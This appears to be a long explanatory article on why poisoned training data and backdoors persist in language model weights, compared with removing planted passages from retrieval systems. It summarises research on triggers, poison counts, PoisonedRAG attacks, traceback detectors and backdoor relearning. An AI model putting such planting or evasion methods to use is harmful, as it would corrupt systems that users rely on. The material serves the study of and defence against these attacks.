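# Why poisoned training data is hard to remove from a language model's weights

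## What poisoned training data is, and what removing it would mean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters some of the text, the developer trains on it without noticing, and the finished model behaves in a way the attacker chose. Deleting the text from the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. How hard the behaviour is to remove depends on how a language model stores what it learns and on what "remove" means.

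### Weights, triggers and backdoors

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, often billions of them, and they determine its output. Training sets the weights by repeating one operation many thousands of times. In each gradient step, a program measures how badly the model predicted a small batch of text, works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

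new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

Developers train language models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through software tools). These stages are fine-tuning on examples, preference training on judgements of which answers are better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks.

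Poisoned data is training text that someone has planted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. The change may appear in all situations or only under a condition the attacker picked. The conditional kind is called a backdoor, and the word, string or situation that activates it is called the trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. A virus scanner can't find a backdoor because the model contains no malicious program, and ordinary use rarely reveals one because the model behaves normally almost all the time.

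A trigger can be a whole software project rather than a secret word. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security vendor AISLE, describes models that repair flaws correctly in code from any normal project. In code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they repair the flaw but also slip in one extra line. The models recognise the project from file paths and coding style, and the developer trained them not to react to other operating-system kernels.

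Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A stealthy backdoor also needs a low false-trigger rate, so that the behaviour almost never appears on ordinary inputs. A model can have an attack success rate of 100% and a false-trigger rate near zero, and still get normal results on a standard test.

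### How poison gets in

Poisoned data can enter most easily through the public web, because pretraining uses pages that anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into each training set. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked on the largest models even though they read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This is evidence against the assumption that a bigger dataset dilutes the poison. However, gibberish is a crude behaviour, chosen partly because the researchers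 could measure it without any post-training, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards.

Attackers can also target post-training. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that the practicality of doing so has been studied less. A developer may also introduce poison by downloading a ready-made dataset, or by skipping most of the training and downloading a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that someone else has produced.

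In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned downloads, both datasets and checkpoints, can make coding agents run an attacker's commands on the victim's machine, which is called remote code execution. The same month, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, tested an attack of this type on two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three programs for running coding agents. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the poisoned models also beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing scores would have had a reason to pick the poisoned one.

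The attacker in that experiment controlled the whole fine-tuning process, which gave them much more power than someone who posts documents on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. The victim is also worse off, because someone who downloaded a checkpoint may have only the weights, while a developer who trained on poisoned web text at least has the text.

### Three meanings of "removed"

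Someone who claims to have removed a backdoor may mean that the planted behaviour no longer appears in tests. If the behaviour has stopped but some of what the model learned from the poisoned data is still in the weights, the result is suppression. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish suppression from more thorough removal, and they cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

A stronger claim is that nobody can easily revive the association between trigger and behaviour. Any model that can learn at all can learn a backdoor, so "easily" should be judged against a model that never saw the poison. If the repaired model picks up the behaviour faster, something was left over. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows why this comparison matters. It describes a search for small changes to the input that would bring a backdoor back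 in models that defences had supposedly purified. The first method worked, but it also worked on a clean model, so its success was not evidence of a leftover backdoor. Showing that the purified models were different required adding a penalty to rule out changes that also worked on a clean model.

The strongest claim is exact removal, which means that training without the poison could have produced the model. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different models if they start from different random weights or use the documents in a different order. There is therefore no single correct clean model to recover. Exact removal implies the weaker claims, since such a model has no more trace of the poison than any other clean model. The reverse does not hold, because exact removal is a claim about where the weights came from, and a model can pass every available test without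 meeting that standard.

### A model that relearns from five examples

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) describes a case where poisoned data was removed in one of these senses but not in another. Fu and Gao froze the weights of a small open model, about half a billion in all, and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes up less than 1% of the total. They trained only the adapter, on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. After training, the exact trigger activated the backdoor on all 12 test prompts.

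They then repaired the adapter without retraining it, by finding the direction in which its output shifts most when a phrase is added to a prompt and deleting that direction from its weights. This takes about a second. On 1,000 new triggered queries, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to zero, which suggests a true rate of at most about 0.4% on queries of the same kind.

Next they fine-tuned the repaired model and several comparison models on five poisoned examples. The table gives the attack success rate after each pass over these examples.

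| Starting model | Before | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, then repaired | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, then adapter set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

The repair succeeded by the first meaning but failed by the second, since the repaired model relearned in one pass what the never-poisoned model needed two passes to learn. Training error over the first pass averaged 0.399 for the repaired model and 2.270 for the never-poisoned model, so the repaired model began with most of the learning already done. The repair was therefore not exact removal either.

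The gap is small, though, at one pass over five examples. An attacker who can fine-tune the victim's model can plant a new backdoor in a clean one with hardly more effort. The experiment is mainly useful for diagnosis, because relearning speed reveals that part of the association survived in the weights even though a direct test had found nothing. The experiment doesn't show whether the surviving part would ever cause harm without fresh poison.

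The third row of the table shows exact removal without retraining. The original weights never changed, so setting the adapter to zero restores the original model. This also discards everything the adapter learned from the 1,000 harmless instructions. A developer who wants to keep that training and remove only the poison needs something like the model in the last row, which has to come from training on clean data. That model resisted the five examples better than the original did, so even a repair that matched the original would fall short of clean fine-tuning.

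### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that poison is hard to remove from weights rests on four premises:

1. The weights hold no separate record of the poisoned text that someone could delete.
2. The training examples that caused the behaviour are hard to identify.
3. Exact removal requires retraining without those examples, and retraining is expensive.
4. Cheaper repairs leave something behind, or nobody can verify that they have not.

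The first three make exact removal difficult. They would matter little in practice if an easy repair were known to be good enough, so the argument also needs the fourth. How far each of the four holds depends on the model, the attack and what the defender has to work with.

A retrieval system shows a model documents from a stored collection when the model answers, so an operator can find a poisoned document and delete it. Weights have no such entries, and Syros and colleagues observe that nobody can inspect them directly the way one reads source code. A backdoor can still be confined to one part of a model. Fu and Gao's was entirely inside the adapter. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of the network, and reports that frontier AI agents can spot the edits as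 anomalies. Kobie reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Because the attacker edits the weights by hand, the small number of neurons doesn't show how widely ordinary training spreads a backdoor.

How hard it is to find the examples that caused the behavior depends mostly on the size of the training dataset and what the defender already knows. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, roughly 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens were poisoned. Fu and Gao trained their adapter on 1,050 examples, few enough for one person to read. If the trigger is a fixed string and the defender knows it, a text search will find the documents that contain it. If the trigger is a situation, as with AISLE's kernel code, there is no string to search for.

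The time and compute needed for retraining vary just as widely. Fu and Gao's clean adapter took 531 seconds to train. Pretraining a large model again takes far more, and the developer still has to know which data to leave out or else drop whole sources on suspicion. Someone who downloaded a checkpoint and never had the training data may have no way to achieve exact removal by retraining. Their best option is often to go back to an earlier checkpoint that they trust, if one exists.

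Repairs that need less computation also differ in how much of the backdoor they leave. Fu and Gao repeated a two-sided version of their repair, deleting one further direction each time. After one round, 58% of the adapter's response to the trigger remained, and the model relearned the backdoor completely in a single pass over the five examples. After six rounds, 12% remained, and one pass no longer revived the backdoor. By then the repairs had also shrunk the adapter's whole contribution to the model by about two-thirds, so the method had gone much of the way toward deleting the adapter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found a similar spread in a model that handles both images and text. Models repaired by pruning, which cuts out suspect parts of the network, regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 poisoned samples,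 while a model repaired by deleting directions from the weights withstood considerably more. The comparison did not include a never-poisoned model, so it ranks the repairs but doesn't show how close the best of them came to matching one.

Verification is harder in practice than in these experiments, because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. They knew what to test because they knew the trigger, the behaviour and the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a model usually knows none of this, and Syros and colleagues report that there is no established procedure for certifying that it is free of backdoors.

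## Deleting a poisoned document from a retrieval system

When a planted document misleads a retrieval system, the operator can still examine the text responsible, because the model read it just before answering.

### How a retrieval system answers

Engineers usually call this setup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, typically about a paragraph long. A small neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. An index stores the embeddings so that a program can search them quickly.

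When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding too and looks for the passages that score highest on a measure such as

similarity = question embedding · passage embedding

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The program takes the top few passages, often five, and puts them into the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer. Its weights stay the same throughout, so a passage that corrupts one answer has no effect on the next unless the program fetches it again.

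### How planted passages corrupt an answer

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues measured how little planted text an attacker needs. They used three standard question sets, each with its own collection: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). For each factual question they picked, they chose a wrong answer and added five passages meant to produce it. The simulated attacker could add text but could not read the collection or query the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

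A planted passage has to be similar enough to the question for the program to fetch it, and it also has to persuade the model. Passages that the program fetched every time but that argued for no particular answer succeeded on only 3% of the Natural Questions items. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five fetched passages were planted:

| Planted among five fetched | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
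|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Going by the table, an operator who deletes four planted passages but misses the fifth could still see the wrong answer about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. This doesn't strictly contradict the table, because a clean passage might not contain the answer.

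These are old models. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 96%, 98% and 86% of the time. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) fetched 50 passages instead of five, which leaves room for many more clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 67%, 87% and 64% of the time against GPT-3.5-turbo. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than others. Success rates against the best current models may therefore be lower.

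### Tracing a wrong answer through five passages

An operator who logs which passages the program fetched for each answer already has a short list of suspects. They can rerun the question without one of the passages and see what changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for this test, which researchers call leave-one-out:

score of passage *i* = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except *i*)

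A large positive score means that the answer depended on passage *i*.

In an invented example, a user reports that the system gave 1947 as the year a bridge opened, when the correct year is 1932. The log lists five fetched passages, and the operator reruns the question with different subsets of them.

| Passages the model reads | Probability of "1947" | Score of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 | – |
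| All but passage 1 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| All but passage 2 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| All but passage 3 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| All but passage 4 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| All but passage 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Only 1, 3 and 5 | 0.03 | 3.40 |

Passages 2 and 4 both give the false date. Removing just one has little effect because the other still supports the wrong answer, so the operator sees the effect only after removing both. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports the same problem in long visual documents, where a model can still give an answer after its source is masked if the input contains another copy. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so the operator can try them all. The 50 retrieved passages in *TracLLM* (2025) have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the operator needs a shortcut such as testing each passage alone.

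The operator now deletes passages 2 and 4 and asks the question again. The program replaces them with the passages that had ranked sixth and seventh. If one of those is also planted, the model may answer 1947 again, and the operator repeats the procedure until all five fetched passages are clean. The model then receives the same five passages as it would have before the attack, and since its weights never changed, it answers as it did then.

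### Automating the search

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates this loop with a program called RAGForensics. The program starts from a question and a wrong answer a user has reported. It fetches the top five passages and has a language model judge whether each one pushes toward the reported answer. It removes those that do, fetches again, and stops once it has found five that don't.

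They tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and the same three question sets. RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. For comparison, they tried flagging passages to which a language model assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, this method missed every planted passage because the planted text reads like normal prose. RAGForensics does better largely because it uses the reported answer to guide its search.

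Because of that dependence, RAGForensics can't start until someone notices a wrong answer, and it handles only attacks that aim at one particular answer. Its judging model also doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a user who reported a correct answer as wrong could get accurate passages deleted. The evidence is mixed on whether attackers can defeat the method by disguising their passages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested attacks that put the correct answer into the planted passages to confuse the judge, and accuracy stayed at 96.4% or above. But *Who Taught the Lie?*, a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker deliberately hides the connection between passage and answer.

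The follow-up's own program, RAGOrigin, relies less on that connection. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the model five passages at a time, moving down the ranking until half of the blocks tried have failed to produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen suspects out of millions. It then scores each suspect on its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It splits the suspects into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

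Some wrong answers aren't caused by the document collection. To identify them, RAGForensics removes the passages it has flagged and runs the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it did not come from an attack on the collection. A model with poisoned weights would also repeat the wrong answer, so this test can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary error.

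### Screening before anyone complains

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method, TRACE, that runs before the model answers and needs no reported error. It exploits the fact that PoisonedRAG plants several passages that all argue for the same answer. For every token in a fetched passage, TRACE computes how strongly a small change to that token's embedding would alter the probability that the model begins with a stock phrase:

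influence of token = ‖gradient of log P("Yes, the answer is:" | passage)‖

TRACE takes this gradient with respect to the token's embedding, so the weights stay fixed. It selects the five most influential tokens in each passage, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and keeps any phrase that appears in at least *a*₁ passages. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase in place of the stock opening. If the same tokens from the phrase are highly influential in at least *a*₂ passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

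The detector's best reported detection and false-alarm rates come from different threshold settings. With *a*₁ = 3 and *a*₂ = 2, it detected more than 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six small models Chen and colleagues tested. With both thresholds at 4, the false-alarm rate fell below 10%. A compromise with *a*₁ = 4 and *a*₂ = 3 detected 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean queries, averaged over three models. The table shows how that compromise performed with different numbers of passages. False alarms occur on queries with no planted passages, so their rate depends on how many passages the program fetches, not how many an attacker plants.

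| Fetched | Planted among them | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.4% | 84.8% |

With one planted passage among five, an alarm was slightly less likely than on a clean query, so alarms at these thresholds don't help the operator detect an attack. Lowering both thresholds to 2 raised detection to 68.4%, but looser thresholds also allow more coincidental matches. Even in the first row, false alarms would far outnumber real ones if attacks were rare. If one query in a thousand were attacked, TRACE would raise about 130 false alarms per thousand queries and catch fewer than one attack.

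TRACE also responds when passages agree, whether or not they are right. On 17 clean queries where at least three passages supported the correct answer, it raised an alarm 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend using it as a first screen and having someone investigate its alerts, which seems right given these numbers.

### What deletion leaves behind

The bridge example assumed that a deleted entry is gone. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, three programs that store and search embeddings. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each and deleted 500. ChromaDB's queries no longer returned the deleted entries, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. The type of FAISS index they used has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which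 suggests that the entries were still there, though the file format prevented the researchers from extracting them.

The information left in deleted embeddings is a serious privacy problem. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered about a quarter of the names from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. This matters less for poisoning, because a passage can't reach the model if no query returns it. The more practical danger is that an operator will restore a backup from before the cleanup and bring the planted documents back.

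A deleted entry can, however, still affect which other passages the program fetches. These programs search by moving between neighbouring embeddings in a graph, and they can still move through entries that are only marked as deleted. In a FAISS test with 1,000 passages and queries close to 50 deleted ones, 95% of the result sets differed depending on whether the entries were marked as deleted or removed. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, also found that the average embedding of the fetched passages shifted after a deletion, by more than their baseline in 53 of 54 comparisons. Some shift is unavoidable because another passage takes the deleted one's place. They did not test whether a planted answer survived.

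Deleting a document may not restore a retrieval system to exactly its earlier state. Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the deleted entries that searches still pass through, and is the closest equivalent to exactly removing data from a model's weights. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' comparison of ways to handle 500 deleted entries, a full rebuild took 2.25 seconds.

Wrong answers are harder to clean up once they have been saved outside the collection. An application that stores answers for reuse will keep serving a wrong one until someone clears the store. Agents that save notes for later tasks have a similar problem. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the attack got an agent that ran its own searches to give the planted answer 72%, 58% and 52% of the time. If an agent then saves that answer in its own words, the note is a new entry that remains after the original document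 is deleted. An operator can search and clean stored notes like any other collection, but has to know to look there. A log linking each note to the passages behind it would help.

If a developer later trains a model on saved answers, the wrong ones become poisoned training data, and deleting the source document no longer helps. These risks follow from how the systems work, but the tracing experiments did not measure them. A few wrong answers might be too few to have an effect. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, 100 poisoned documents were too few, though 50 examples were enough to poison Fu and Gao's adapter.

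Poison is therefore easier to remove from a retrieval collection than from a model's weights, but only until a model trains on what the collection produced. Within the collection, the operator's main advantage is being able to test a suspect passage with one more query, by removing the passage and asking the question again. The equivalent test for a training document is to retrain the model without it. Influence functions attempt to estimate the result without retraining.

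## How training stores a poisoned association in the weights

Each batch of training text changes a very large number of weights by small amounts, and the next batch changes many of the same weights again. The training program keeps only the result, so the weights, unlike a retrieval collection, contain no separate entry for each document.

### Why nobody can subtract a document

An invented model with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. It computes

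score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where x₁ stands for ordinary content and is 1 for every document, and x₂ is 1 only if the document contains the trigger. A higher score makes the planted behaviour more likely. Ordinary documents have a target score of −2. Poisoned documents, which contain the trigger, have a target of 2. With squared error (halved, to keep the formula tidy), the gradients are

error = score − target

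gradient on w₁ = error · x₁

gradient on w₂ = error · x₂

Both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and ordinary and poisoned documents alternate.

| Step | Document | Score | Target | Error | w₁ after | w₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Poisoned | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Poisoned | 0.75 | 2 | −1.25 | −0.125 | 2.125 |

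About forty steps later, both weights are within 0.01 of their final values, w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 4. The model then gives ordinary documents a score of −2 and triggered ones a score of 2, so it has a working backdoor.

Suppose the developer has a log of every weight change and learns after step 4 that steps 2 and 4 used poison. Subtracting those two changes gives w₁ = −2.25 and w₂ = 0, but training on the two ordinary documents alone would have given w₁ = −1.5 and w₂ = 0. The subtraction overshoots because the correction at step 3 was large only because step 2 had just pushed w₁ the wrong way. Subtracting the poisoned document's changes doesn't remove its effect on the updates from other documents. In a real training run, every batch after the first poisoned one starts from altered weights, and a full log would need an entry for billions of weights at every step.

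### Why clean text leaves the backdoor alone

If the developer keeps training on ordinary documents after the two weights have settled, hoping that the backdoor fades, w₂ stays at 4 no matter how many documents follow. In an ordinary document x₂ is 0, so the gradient on w₂, which is the error times x₂, is 0 however large the error is.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

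new w₂ = w₂ × (1 − step size × decay)

If the step size times the decay is 0.00001, then w₂ shrinks from 4 to 4 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.6, after 10,000 steps. The ordinary documents keep w₁ near −2, so the score on triggered documents falls from 2 to about 1.6. The score would take roughly 69,000 steps to reach zero.

A document that contains the trigger but continues normally has a much larger effect. Its x₂ is 1 and its target is −2, so the error is 4, and one step of 0.5 cuts w₂ from 4 to 2. The backdoor survives clean training because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, but it would not take many documents like this one to remove it.

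Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found the same contrast in real models. They planted eight backdoors in models of up to 8 billion weights and then trained copies for 20 more steps. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training on ordinary web text did not lower the attack success rates. When 1% of the texts contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the original, harmless continuation, the training suppressed that backdoor. The comparison covers only a short period of clean training, and a defender must know the trigger to write the corrective texts.

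### Where the two-weight example fails

The example gives the trigger its own weight, so a defender could remove the backdoor by setting w₂ to zero. A real network has no separate input for the trigger. It detects the trigger from the text, using weights that also process everything else. Clean training has no effect on w₂ in the example, but in a real network it adjusts these shared weights and, as a side effect, disturbs the association weakly and irregularly. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly during further clean pretraining.

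Bouger and colleagues' results also suggest that different backdoors share weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, one trigger switched the output to French, another switched it to German, and two more forced it into capitals or lower case. Training the model to ignore the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, even though the triggers had no words in common. Training it to ignore a trigger that produced one fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost intact, so the overlap is only partial.

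### How many poisoned documents it takes

If ordinary text barely touches the association, adding more of it should not dilute the poison much, and the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For every combination of size and dataset, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each version three times with different random starts.

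The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

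In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved checkpoints. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The stage of training also made little difference. Four batches of entirely poisoned examples produced a high attack success rate whether the model had already trained on 35,000 batches or 142,000.

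Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the association takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned examples, though they did not test this separately. Their suggestion fits how training works, because each batch produces one change to the weights. Fifty poisoned examples spread across fifty batches therefore contribute to fifty changes, each starting from the result of the last.

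The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly describe backdoors as memorisation of a repeated element, such as a word, phrase or style. They found that memorisation is stronger when the element recurs more often in the training data.

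The figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one way of planting it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the released models of Apertus, an open model family. The Apertus pretraining text included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour: switching to German in response to a trigger. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests, plausibly because there were so few examples.

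### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases where an attack hardly worked until they added clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They kept only lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the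 prompt contained the name, and none when it did not.

Longer training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German output peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

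Passing a trait from one model to another through unrelated numbers is unusual and depends on both models starting from the same weights, so Clarke and colleagues also looked for the effect in other settings.

| Poisoned data | Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that have fallen out of use | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
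| Answers that game a grading rule | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a patch and a wrong label | Misreads other digits that have the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third result is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest, because the original model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time and the percentages are the highest each run reached during training. The image experiment used a small classifier and has the cleanest control. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits, without the patch, raised the error rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

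The two-weight model can reproduce the effect with one change. In most of these experiments the trigger is only a name, while the task fills the rest of the prompt, so let x₁ be 10 for every training example. If all the documents are poisoned, x₁ and x₂ always occur together, and the data can't show which of them matters. The gradient on w₁ is ten times the gradient on w₂, so w₁ changes ten times as much, and training ends with w₁ ≈ 0.2 and w₂ ≈ 0.02. On a chat prompt that contains the trigger but not the training task, the score is just w₂, so the poison has almost no effect. Adding ordinary documents with the same x₁ and a target of −2 lowers w₁ to −0.2. Only w₂ can then raise the score of the poisoned documents to their target, so it rises to 4.

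Clarke and colleagues' own version is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so keeps the model close to where it started. It predicts how much of the planted trait appears on chat prompts that contain the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The match between the clean task and the poisoned one is q, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalty works like a supply of extra examples without the trait: *a* of them contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. For their illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500, which gives these values:

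| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Predicted share of the trait (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

The formula is broadly right, including in requiring a minimum amount of poison and clean data that resembles it. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from the prompts. The formula's 0.76 is close to the measured 72.0%, but this means little because they chose the constants for illustration. But the formula wrongly predicts that poison alone has almost no effect in any quantity. Google's Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The formula also leaves out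 the training algorithm, even though the German answers never appeared when they used plain gradient descent instead of their usual, more elaborate method.

Clarke and colleagues tested small models and did not test pretraining, but their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents each began with ordinary text before the trigger, and the rest of the training set was full of text without the trigger. The model therefore probably had, from the start, all the contrast it could use between text with and without the trigger.

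An example's effect therefore depends on what else is in the training set, which makes poison harder to remove. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it alone may find nothing. The harmless number lists were also a cause of the backdoor, because the model would not have learned it without them.

### Where backdoors sit in the network

Even if many documents shape a backdoor, it could end up in one small part of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with 8 billion weights. Each layer has several dozen attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that the next layer takes as input.

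Researchers often use activation patching to find which components contribute to the planted behaviour. They run the model once with the trigger and once without it, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. In the reverse test, ablation, they switch a component off and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They ranked roughly a thousand attention heads by how much each contributed to the planted output, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. They summarise the result as a fall of over 90% in attack success rate after switching off 32 heads, about 3% of the total, but the full results vary much more than this summary suggests.

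| Model | Planted behaviour | No heads off | 8 off | 16 off | 32 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 | Obeys harmful requests | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
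| Qwen2.5 | Obeys harmful requests | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

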